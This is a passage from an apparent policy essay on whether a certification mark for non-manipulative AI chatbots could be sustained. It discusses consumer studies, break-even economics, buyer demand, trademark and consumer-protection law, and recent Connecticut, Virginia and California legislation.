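Many organic farmers choose not to get certified. *Lending credence* (Holland, 2016) cites surveys in which about 40% in Texas and more than half in California had no certification. In Holland's model, the usual rule, that certification pays when the higher price covers its cost, holds only if buyers trust the certifier but not the producer. A farmer whose customers already trust him gains little from a certificate. Likewise, the AI companies with the best reputations may have the least use for a mark, which would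 leave it to little-known companies.

### Whether people respond to labels

In a 2025 Pew survey cited by Papakonstantinou and colleagues, 59% of Americans had little or no confidence that companies would develop and use AI responsibly. A mark might relieve some of that distrust, but its effect is uncertain. *Bridging the Communication Gap* (2025) notes that one earlier study found that labels increased trust in AI, while another found no evidence that they did. *Formal verification for robo-advisors* (2025) mentions a possible explanation from earlier research, a "trust tipping point" beyond which a label adds nothing because people already trust the product.

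In *The impact of labeling automotive AI as "trustworthy" or "reliable"*, Dorsch and Deroy (2024) gave 478 people guidelines for either "trustworthy" or "reliable" AI in cars. Those who read "trustworthy" expected the technology to be easier to use and more benevolent, but their judgements of particular driving scenarios did not differ significantly from the other group's.

*Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which 2,610 people discussed a real conflict with a sycophantic chatbot. Some saw a banner throughout the conversation warning that the chatbot might agree with them even when they were wrong. The warning slightly reduced trust and the intention to return, by 0.11 to 0.18 standard deviations. It did not significantly change how sure people were that they had been in the right, or how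 willing they were to make amends. A label may therefore move some customers from one chatbot to another, but it does little for those who stay. This is a reason for the mark to require changes to the product, provided the small shift in customers brings in enough money to pay for them.

People who distrust a certifier may also distrust a company that displays its seal. In *Why so skeptical?*, Lins, Greulich and colleagues (2024) showed 757 Americans the website of an invented cloud storage service with an invented security seal. Most of them then read one of four news articles, which described the seal as reliable or unreliable and the body that issued it as credible or not. Bad news about either the seal or the issuing body alone was enough to make readers more sceptical. Readers who mistrusted the issuing body also tended to mistrust the storage company and to suspect it of using the seal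 to manipulate them.

A scandal at one certifier could therefore hurt honest companies that carry an AI mark, and they might drop it just when its survival most depends on them. Everyone in the experiment saw a seal, so it does not show whether a seal is better than none. None of these experiments measured what people would pay for a chatbot certified as non-manipulative.

### A break-even example

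*Reclaiming the Digital Commons* (2023) proposes a certificate for AI companies that use only responsibly sourced training data. It gives three conditions for such a scheme to work. Buyers must be able to tell which companies have the certificate, some buyers must care, and the business from those buyers must cover the extra cost.

Suppose a fitness company has one million users who each pay $120 a year. Manipulative sales tactics add another 12%, or $14.40 per user. Certification costs $300,000 a year, or 30 cents per user. If the company gives up the tactics and buys the mark, it needs $14.70 more from each user to be as well off as before. It could get this in any of three ways:

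- It could raise its price by 12.25%, or about $1.23 a month, without losing any users.
- It could attract 122,500 more users at the old price. If each of them costs $60 a year to serve, it would need 245,000.
- It could keep its users longer. Someone who would have stayed for 12 months would have to stay for about 13 and a half.

In general, the price increase the company needs, as a share of the old price, is

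g + C/(Nv),

where g is the share that manipulation adds to revenue, C is the yearly cost of certification, N is the number of users and v is what each pays in a year. With one million users, the second term is only 0.25%, so free certification would hardly help. The company's real cost is the $14.4 million it no longer earns from manipulation. A company with 10,000 users that had to pay the same $300,000 would need a 37% increase, which is why small companies need a levy or a cheaper test.

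The result depends mostly on g. If the tactics added only 1%, an increase of 1.25% would be enough. If sponsors' commissions added 40%, the company would need 40.25%, and few subscribers would pay that for a quality they cannot observe.

Many users will also ignore the mark. In the model by Zhang and colleagues, the better product's average advantage in buyers' eyes is

λv − ℓ,

where λ is the share of buyers who understand the certificate, v is now what the hidden quality is worth to them, and ℓ is a drawback that everyone notices. In their model the drawback is slowness, but it could equally be the flattery that users miss. If honesty is worth $6 a month to people who understand the mark, and the missing flattery makes the chatbot worth $1.50 less to everyone, a quarter of buyers must understand the mark before the honest chatbot is the more attractive one at the same price. If it also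 costs $1.23 more, the share rises to about 45%.

The company might prefer to certify only a premium version. If 200,000 users chose it, the company would give up the tactics only for them and would need an extra $15.90 a year from each, or $1.33 a month. That may well be easier to sell than a price increase for everyone. But the company would keep manipulating the other 800,000 users, who probably have less money. The standard owner should therefore allow the logo only on the premium version and require the company to say plainly that the ordinary version is not certified.

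A company also needs to do better than break even to have a reason to keep its promise. Once certified, it could secretly resume the tactics and earn $14.4 million a year. If it has a 50% chance of being caught and losing the mark for a year, the mark must be worth at least $28.8 million a year to make cheating unprofitable. Frequent covert checks reduce that figure, so a scheme that uses them can survive with weaker demand.

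### How security reports became a condition of sale

Organisations that buy for many people can create demand for the mark when individual subscribers do not. SOC 2, the security report that Delve's customers wanted, spread through demand from such buyers. The American Institute of CPAs introduced it in 2011. Until then, companies that stored other companies' data had often used SAS 70, a standard for auditing controls over financial reporting, as makeshift proof that the data was safe.

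No general law requires a SOC 2 report, so the demand comes from customers. A bank that gives customer data to a supplier may have to answer for a breach, so it employs people to ask about security before signing a contract. A common report lets the supplier pay for one audit and show the result to every customer, instead of each customer having to inspect the supplier or send it a long questionnaire. Customers usually want a new report each year, which gives the supplier a reason to keep its controls in place. The audit also covers how a company manages its own suppliers, which spreads the demand to them.

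The accusations against Delve suggest that buyers can care more about having an audit report than about security. If nobody in the purchasing department reads the report, the vendor has little reason to pay for more than the cheapest auditor. An employer that requires an AI mark should therefore name the standard and the minimum test in its contract, and occasionally look up the product in the register.

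Employers have some reason to care about manipulation. An assistant that steers staff towards a sponsor's software wastes the employer's money, and one that praises a bad plan may do more harm. The evidence on flattery at work is mixed. Naveed and Fain found no significant difference in the quality of people's final emails, but they cite an experiment by Bo and colleagues in which a sycophantic assistant kept people from correcting their misconceptions in a technical task. In the break-even example, a few employers with a combined 122,500 staff would cover the whole loss if serving them added no costs.

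Governments buy on a similar scale. American federal agencies already expect cloud suppliers to pass a common security assessment called FedRAMP. In July 2025, a presidential order required agencies to buy only language models that meet principles of "truth-seeking" and "ideological neutrality". Governments can therefore make an AI model's conduct a condition of sale, but they may choose conditions that suit their politics. An AI mark would be safer if it depended on several large public buyers rather than one.

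### App stores, schools, insurers and investors

App stores could create demand for the mark faster than anyone else, because most fitness and companion apps depend on them. Google's store already shows a badge on some apps that have passed an independent security review. A store could show a similar badge on apps certified as non-manipulative, or rank them higher. But stores take a commission of up to 30% on subscriptions. In the example, a store could lose up to $4.32 a year for every user the fitness company stopped manipulating, so it would probably act only under pressure from parents or regulators.

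Schools have no such conflict, because they choose products for pupils, answer to parents, and gain nothing when a pupil cannot stop chatting. Many American school districts use a shared standard contract to protect pupils' data, and they could add a requirement for the mark to it. That requirement would not cover companion apps that pupils use at home.

Insurers have little reason to insist on the mark while manipulation leads to so few claims. Investors could ask for it before funding a company, but in the venture-capital survey that Papakonstantinou and colleagues cite, only 27% of respondents felt their firms had expertise in responsible AI. Investors also look closely at growth, and manipulation would make the fitness company's accounts look $14.4 million better. They may become more interested in the mark if lawsuits start to make that income look risky.

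### Which products could sustain a mark

A voluntary mark has the best chance of surviving where the buyer wants an honest product and can insist on a certificate. The ratings in the table are judgements based on the evidence above.

| Product | Who usually pays | Likely gain from manipulation | Who could insist on the mark | Could a voluntary mark last? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assistants for office staff | Employers and governments | Small | Purchasing departments | Probably |
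| Classroom tools | Schools | Small | School districts | Probably |
| General chatbots, paid plans | Subscribers | Moderate | Employers, wary subscribers | Possibly |
| General chatbots, free plans | Advertisers | Large | Hardly anyone | Doubtful |
| Fitness and language apps | Subscribers | Moderate | App stores | Only if app stores insist |
| Shopping assistants paid by commission | Sellers | Large | Hardly anyone | Unlikely |
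| Companion apps | Users and advertisers | Large | App stores | Unlikely |

Companies do not always want the AI products they buy to be honest. An employer wants a truthful assistant for its staff, but a shop wants its customer chatbot to sell, and may accept invented deadlines as long as nobody complains. A mark for office assistants could therefore spread through purchasing much as SOC 2 did, while the same supplier's sales chatbots remain uncertified.

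Free chatbots are the hardest to predict. A company that relies on advertising could earn a lot from steering users, but it also has a reputation to lose and often sells to employers as well. If those employers required the mark for every version of the chatbot, including the free one, their contracts could protect people who pay nothing. But employers have little reason to require that unless their own staff use the free version.

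Companion apps are the least likely to seek a mark, though their users may need it most. Judging by the 2025 tests, Flourish would have passed a criterion on goodbyes without changes, while PolyBuzz and Talkie would have had to rewrite more than half of their farewells. A voluntary mark would probably attract apps like Flourish and leave PolyBuzz and Talkie unchanged.

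## Putting law behind the mark

A voluntary mark covers only the companies that choose it, and its owner can punish cheating only by withdrawing it. Legislators can penalize false use of the mark, make careless certifiers pay damages, and give certified companies some protection in court. That protection can backfire by giving companies another reason to look for the most lenient certifier.

### Punishing false marks

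American trademark law has a category for certification marks. The owner lets other companies use the mark on products that meet a standard, but does not put it on its own products. The owner has to file the standard with the trademark office, which does not judge whether it is strict. The owner can lose the registration by losing control of the mark, selling the products it certifies, or refusing a product that meets the standard. A chatbot company therefore could not register a certification mark and award it to its own chatbot, and an owner could not refuse the mark to a rival whose chatbot met the standard.

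The duty to control the mark is fairly light. In 1990, a maker of plastic electrical fittings tried to cancel UL's registration because substandard and counterfeit fittings carried the UL mark. A federal appeals court ruled for UL, holding that an owner must take reasonable steps to control its mark but need not catch every misuse. The owner of an AI mark could sue a company that copied the logo. If the copying was wilful, a court could award up to $2 million for each type of product, but the owner would have to find the copies and pay the lawyers.

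The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) Act covers companies that call their products non-manipulative without using a certification logo. It bans deceptive business practices, and the FTC expects advertisers to have a reasonable basis for a factual claim before they make it. A company that advertises a "manipulation-free" chatbot must therefore already have evidence for that claim. This rule suits a credence attribute such as non-manipulation, because customers do not have to prove that the chatbot manipulated them.

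The FTC has also pursued companies that sold seals implying checks they had not done. In 2011, it acted against Tested Green, which had sold environmental certificates to more than 100 customers for $189.95 or $549.95 each and, according to the FTC, had tested none of them. A year earlier, it settled with ControlScan, whose website seals displayed the current date although the company did not check the sites daily. A date on an AI mark should therefore be the date of the last test.

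The penalties are usually small. The FTC generally cannot fine a company for a first deceptive claim, only for breaking a later order, and in 2021 the Supreme Court took away its main way of recovering customers' money. TRUSTe's settlement, which came to less than $200 for each missed review, was typical of the penalties a negligent certifier faces.

European law is stricter on paper. The EU's blacklist of unfair commercial practices includes displaying a trust mark without the necessary authorisation, and a regulator does not have to show that the mark misled anyone. Another entry bans companies from claiming an approval while breaking its terms. That would cover a fitness company that passed the test in March and secretly gave its chatbot a new sales pitch in April, provided the terms of the mark forbade this. Neither entry applies to a certifier that examined the product and missed its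 faults.

### The implants that TÜV Rheinland approved

Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP), a French company, made silicone breast implants. European law required a private certifier, known as a notified body, to approve such devices before sale, and PIP hired TÜV Rheinland, a large German certifier. TÜV examined the implants' design and the company's quality system. For years, PIP filled most of its implants with a cheap industrial silicone instead of the medical-grade silicone described in its documents. French regulators discovered this in March 2010, after surgeons reported unusual numbers of ruptures. By then, hundreds of thousands of women had PIP implants. The founder, Jean-Claude Mas, later received a four-year prison sentence.

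TÜV had visited the factory eight times between November 1998 and November 2008, always with advance notice. Mas told police that his staff hid the evidence before these visits. In those ten years, TÜV never examined PIP's business records or had an implant tested. Women who sued argued that the invoices would have shown that PIP was buying far too little medical-grade silicone for the number of implants it sold. Inspectors could have made the same kind of check in the Missouri organic grain fraud.

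PIP went bankrupt, so the women sought compensation from TÜV, which said that PIP had deceived it too. One of them, Elisabeth Schmitt, sued TÜV in Germany for €40,000, and her case reached the EU's Court of Justice. The court ruled in February 2017 that a notified body has no general duty to make surprise visits, test devices or read business records, but must do whatever is necessary to find out if there is evidence that a device may break the rules. The court added that notified bodies exist to protect patients, but left each country to decide when a careless one owes them damages.

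Germany's highest civil court rejected Schmitt's claim four months later because there was no evidence that TÜV had ignored a warning sign. In France, a commercial court found against TÜV in 2013, an appeal court reversed that ruling in 2015, and the highest civil court overturned the reversal in 2018. In 2021, appeal courts in Aix-en-Provence and Paris found TÜV negligent. These rulings came more than ten years after the fraud was exposed, even though the product had visibly ruptured inside people.

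The dispute arose largely because the rules did not specify what a certifier had to check. The EU has since required notified bodies to make a surprise visit at least once every five years and to test samples. An AI scheme should specify the checks from the start. The certifier's contract should require the covert tests and the comparison of logs with bills, and state that users may rely on them.

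### How far damages would keep a certifier honest

The threat of damages changes the honesty condition from the discussion of client-pays certification. If exposure costs a certifier damages D as well as its future profits, it refuses any side gain b that satisfies

b ≤ q(δπ/(1 − δ) + D).

With a 2% chance of exposure and future profits worth $18 million, the limit was $360,000. Damages of $50 million would raise it to $1.36 million. But if one client supplies a third of the certifier's profits, the certifier would fail that client's product only if damages exceeded $282 million. A certifier that earns $2 million a year could not pay anything close to that. An insurer might pay instead, but then the certifier itself would lose little.

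Manipulated users would also find it harder to sue than the women with PIP implants did, because each user loses little and may not notice. Only a group action on behalf of thousands of customers would be worth a lawyer's time, and it would need evidence from the company's logs.

Unlimited liability would also do harm. An honest test of 3,000 conversations can easily miss a violation that occurs once in 10,000, and no sensible certifier would accept an $80,000 fee if every such miss could lead to a lawsuit. A fairer rule would hold certifiers liable when they report tests they did not run or ignore evidence they had. This rule would work best alongside random assignment.

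### What Connecticut enacted

Connecticut has tried to attract companies with a legal benefit. Its legislature passed two versions of the same pilot programme in 2026. The first was section 33 of Senate Bill 5, a broad law on AI and online safety whose signing Governor Lamont announced on 2 June (Office of Governor Ned Lamont's *Governor Lamont Signs Legislation Establishing Youth Online Safety Protections* (2026)). House Bill 5222, enacted as the Connecticut General Assembly's *Public Act No. 26-100* (2026), then repealed that section and put a similar one, section 47, in its place, as the Connecticut General Assembly (2026) explains in its analysis of the bill.

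The pilot runs from October 2027 to 31 March 2031. The state's Department of Consumer Protection may approve up to five "independent verification organisations", which are private certifiers that assess AI models. Under the enacted text, each applicant chooses which harms to cover and proposes an acceptable level of risk, a way to measure it and a target to meet. The department can turn an applicant down, but it does not have to set any safety goals. The act does not mention a seal. Fathom, a non-profit that campaigns for this approach, described the pilot differently, announcing that the state would set the safety goals and that verified products would earn a seal.

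So Connecticut could end up with five certifiers using five standards, and the act does not stop a company from choosing and paying the one it likes best. Would-be certifiers must explain how they will avoid conflicts of interest, and the department can remove a certifier whose process is ineffective or misleading. Certifiers must also set up procedures for reassessing a model after a material change, including a change in how a company uses it. This requirement would suit chatbots well if certifiers count new sales instructions as a material change.

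The legal benefit is narrow. If somebody sues over personal injury or property damage caused by an AI model, the company may show the court that a certifier had verified the model, but only for the risks the certifier covered. The company loses this right if it acted recklessly, misled the certifier or failed to make a correction the certifier required. The evidence is not admissible when the attorney general or a state agency brings the case.

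A certifier could offer to test for manipulation, because the pilot covers "other harms" besides injury, damage and loss of privacy. But the company would gain almost nothing in court by passing. Most victims of manipulation lose money or time, so they could not bring the kind of lawsuit in which the evidence counts. A companion app whose user came to physical harm might be an exception. As written, the act gives companies much more reason to prevent accidents than to treat customers honestly.

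The department must evaluate the pilot by the end of 2028 with help from a policy institute at the University of Connecticut, which reports to the legislature by 31 January 2029. That leaves only 15 months after the start date, and the department will need part of that time to approve certifiers. The institute may consider how many companies took part and how effective the standards were. Participation will be much easier to measure in that time, but a lenient programme would do well on it. The institute would learn more by running the same tests on verified and unverified models, as Edelman did with websites.

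### Virginia's study and California's shrinking bill

VPAP's *SB384* (2026) records that a Virginia bill would originally have had a state agency license verification organisations. Legislators reduced it to a study by the state's technology commission (Virginia General Assembly's *2026 Virginia Uncodified Acts* (2026)), with a report due on 1 November 2026, according to BillTrack50.

California's Senate Bill 813 changed even more. In its March 2025 version, the attorney general would have designated private certifiers, and a certified company could have defeated any claim for injury or property damage unless its misconduct was intentional. Certifiers would have had to explain how they would deal with several serious risks, including "malign persuasion", which is closer to manipulation than anything in the Connecticut act.

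Before a hearing that April, the bill's author agreed to replace the complete defence with a presumption that the certified company had taken due care, which a plaintiff could rebut. By July 2026, the bill contained no protection from lawsuits. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2026) describes a version in which a state commission would write minimum and advanced safety standards. In August, legislators removed the commission and the standards. The software industry association BSA welcomed that change but still opposed the bill as premature.

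California's governor signed what remained of SB 813 on 9 September (LegiScan's *CA SB813*). From January, a state agency will set requirements for certifiers' expertise, methods and independence, under a framework that is voluntary for companies (Office of Senator Jerry McNerney's *Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*). A companion law creates a register of AI auditors by 2029 and bars unregistered auditors from auditing compliance with state law (Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws*, 2026). California has in effect started to build a public accreditation body. That body could check whether the certifier behind an AI mark is independent, but it gives companies no new reason to seek the mark.

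### Incentive or liability shield

Supporters of these laws, like other advocates of certification, argue that government cannot keep up with AI by itself. Gillian Hadfield of Johns Hopkins University, quoted in Fathom's announcement, describes a system in which government sets the safety outcomes, licensed experts verify them, and companies take part for the benefits. Without a legal benefit, most companies would have little reason to volunteer. Connecticut has so far departed from this system by having the certifiers, not the government, propose the outcomes.

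Opponents call the benefit a liability shield. The fullest version of their case is in the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025), an analysis of the bill's first version. It describes a fleet operator that notices serious problems with a certified self-driving system and uses it anyway. If a car killed a pedestrian, her family could recover nothing from the operator or the developer. The operator would also have a reason not to investigate, because ignorance would protect it from a finding of intentional misconduct. The analysis also predicts a race to the bottom among certifiers competing for clients, and notes that Fathom, the bill's sponsor, hoped to become a certifier itself.

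Fathom says it takes no money from companies, including AI developers. That answers the suspicion that the industry pays for its campaign, but someone would still have to pay the certification fees.

How much damage a shield does depends on its strength. Suppose that a company can prevent most injuries by spending $2 million a year on monitoring after certification, and that without monitoring it would expect to pay $5 million a year in damages. If certification removes a share r of those damages, monitoring is still worth its cost as long as

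(1 − r) × 5 > 2,

or r is below 60%. A complete defence puts r close to 100%, and the company stops monitoring. A certificate that only sometimes persuades a jury might reduce damages by 10% or 20%, and the company continues.

| Legal benefit | Where legislators proposed or adopted it | Effect on somebody who sues |
|---|---|---|
| Complete defence | California, March 2025 version | She loses unless the misconduct was intentional |
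| Presumption of due care | California, agreed before the April 2025 hearing | She must offer evidence of carelessness |
| Evidence only | Connecticut, enacted in 2026 | The court weighs the certificate with everything else |
| None | California, July 2026 version | Nothing changes |

The presumption is weaker than it sounds, because a person who sues for negligence usually has to offer evidence of carelessness anyway. Connecticut's version is weaker still. Consumer Attorneys of California, which represents plaintiffs' lawyers, opposed the shield, pointing out that a company can already tell a court that it followed a good standard. If so, Connecticut's companies mainly gain certainty that the court will admit this evidence, and they give up the chance to use it against the state. That benefit is unlikely to make anyone careless, but it may not attract many applicants.

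Giving certified products strong protection from lawsuits is more dangerous when the harm is manipulation than when it is a self-driving car crash. A crash leads to an investigation whether or not the car was certified. With a chatbot, a lawsuit may be the only way for outsiders to see the company's instructions and experiments, since courts can order a company to hand them over. If certification were a complete defence, outsiders would lose this evidence, and a lenient certifier would be even less likely to be exposed.

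### Two decades of safe harbours for children's privacy

The United States has already tried rewarding companies that join a private programme. The Children's Online Privacy Protection Act of 1998 requires websites to get a parent's consent before collecting personal data from a child under 13. An industry body can submit its guidelines to the FTC for approval, and a company that follows approved guidelines counts as complying with the law. Members pay the programme that supervises them. In practice, the programme, rather than the FTC, usually handles their violations.

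The results have been disappointing. In *Won't Somebody Think of the Children?* (2018), Irwin Reyes and colleagues ran 5,855 children's apps on Android phones with software that recorded what data the apps sent. Most of the apps appeared to break the law. The 237 apps they identified as coming from developers in the approved programmes had much the same problems as the rest.

TRUSTe, which ran one of the programmes, paid New York's attorney general $100,000 in 2017 to settle claims that its scans for tracking software had left out most or all of the children's pages on some clients' websites. The FTC did not remove any programme from its list until August 2021, when the system was two decades old. It removed Aristotle International over concerns that Aristotle had not monitored its members sufficiently.

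The law worked better against false claims of membership. Miniclip, a games company, told customers for about four years that it belonged to one of the programmes after its membership had ended, and the FTC took action in 2020. Anyone can check such a claim against a list of members, but finding out whether a member deserves its place takes testing, which few people outside the programmes were doing.

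Since 2025, the FTC has required programmes to publish their members' names and give it more information about how they supervise them. This should make studies like Reyes and colleagues' easier to repeat. But the requirement doesn't change the payments, and a programme that disciplines its members may still lose them to a more lenient one.

### New York makes an audit compulsory

New York City, by contrast, made audits mandatory. Since July 2023, its Local Law 144 has prohibited employers from using certain automated hiring and promotion tools unless an independent auditor has tested the tool for bias within the past year. Employers must publish a summary of the results and tell candidates about the tool. Fines run from $500 to $1,500 per violation.

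The law bars auditors who helped build the tool or have a financial interest in the company, but the employer or the tool's seller chooses and pays the auditor. The audit is mostly arithmetic. If a tool selects 30% of the women who apply and 40% of the men, the women's "impact ratio" is 30/40, or 0.75. American regulators have long treated a ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign of discrimination, but no ratio counts as a failure under Local Law 144. An employer that publishes a ratio of 0.75, or even 0.25, may keep using the tool, though it could be sued under other laws.

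Few employers published audits or notices. For *Null Compliance* (2024), Lucas Wright and colleagues had 155 students search the websites of 391 employers. The students found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates, so fewer than 5% of the employers had posted an audit. The rest did not necessarily break the law. Some probably did not use such tools, and the law applies only if a tool substantially assists or replaces human judgment. Each employer decides whether its own tool meets that test, so one that expects an embarrassing audit can conclude that a manager always has the final say and publish nothing.

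The city did little to find out. New York State's comptroller reported in December 2025 that the responsible department had received only two complaints in two years. Candidates cannot complain about a tool they do not know exists. The department had also reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance. The comptroller's auditors reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 possible cases.

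Making the city's scheme compulsory removed the need to attract applicants, but it did not solve the other problems of voluntary ones. Companies still paid their own assessors, and the city set no pass mark and waited for complaints. A compulsory test for manipulation would need a clear list of the products it covers, so that companies could not exempt themselves, and a regulator that opens user accounts and checks the products itself.

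### Bans and duties of loyalty

Legislators could simply forbid any practice bad enough to justify certifying the products that avoid it. Three Californian groups, including the Children's Advocacy Institute, made a similar argument against the first version of Senate Bill 813. They thought legislators should regulate AI developers like makers of other potentially harmful products, instead of offering them immunity for volunteering. A ban covers companion apps whose makers would never apply for a mark, and it keeps honest companies from losing customers to rivals that ignore the mark.

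Connecticut did this too, in the rest of Senate Bill 5. From January 2027, companion chatbots may not use manipulative techniques to keep minors engaged, such as encouraging them to withdraw from their families or fostering "inappropriate emotional dependence". The attorney general enforces the rule, and users cannot sue under it. The Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 5 in Five* points out that the law does not define inappropriate dependence, so companies will have to guess where it begins. Adults get less protection, mainly reminders that the chatbot is not human and procedures for users who mention suicide. A chatbot that pleads with a lonely 40-year-old not to log off would apparently break none of these rules. The EU's existing and proposed bans on manipulation also protect adults, though the existing ban covers only manipulation involving significant harm.

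A duty of loyalty would be broader. Lawyers and trustees must put their clients' interests before their own, and legal scholars have proposed similar duties for technology companies that hold people's data. Neil Richards and Woodrow Hartzog set out one version in *A Duty of Loyalty for Privacy Law* (2021). Applied to chatbots, it would forbid the fitness company to sell the woman a plan by using what she confided about giving up, whether or not the sales pitch counted as manipulation.

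Lina Khan and David Pozen objected to an earlier proposal of this kind in *A Skeptical View of Information Fiduciaries* (2019). They argued that a company funded by advertising cannot be loyal to its users and also maximise profits for its shareholders. A statute could put the duty to users first, but the company would then have to change how it earns money, so it would fight the law. A duty of loyalty also fits some products badly. People expect a shop's chatbot to favour the shop's goods, so the duty makes more sense for products that present themselves as advisers, assistants or friends.

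The easiest part of such a duty to enforce may be a ban on payments that create a conflict of interest. At the end of 2012, Britain stopped financial advisers from taking commission on the investments they recommended to ordinary customers. A review for the regulator two years later found that sales had shifted away from products that had paid high commissions. Inspectors could look for the payments instead of judging whether each piece of advice was biased. A similar ban for chatbots that give advice would remove the motive behind the steering in the book experiment, and inspectors could enforce it by checking companies' accounts.

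These laws would do more than a voluntary mark to limit manipulation by free chatbots and companion apps, because hardly any buyers would insist on a mark. But they would not stop all of it. A ban on commissions does not stop a company from pushing its own premium plan, and a chatbot can learn from users' ratings to flatter them even if nobody pays for it. Regulators also need to test whether companies are obeying a ban, and most lack the staff and methods to do so. A certification scheme that had run covert test conversations for several years could lend them both.

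A mark could also require more than the law does, for example by extending Connecticut's rules for minors to adults. This is safe only if passing does not protect the company against regulators, a condition Connecticut has already set for its pilot. It is harder to decide what the certifier should do when a product fails a test. Few companies with anything to hide would apply if the certifier had to report every failure to the attorney general, but a certifier that could never report one might learn that an app was exploiting children and have to keep quiet. The contract could give the company 60 days to fix the problem, as it would have after a suspension, and require the certifier to send the evidence to the regulator if the company does not fix it.
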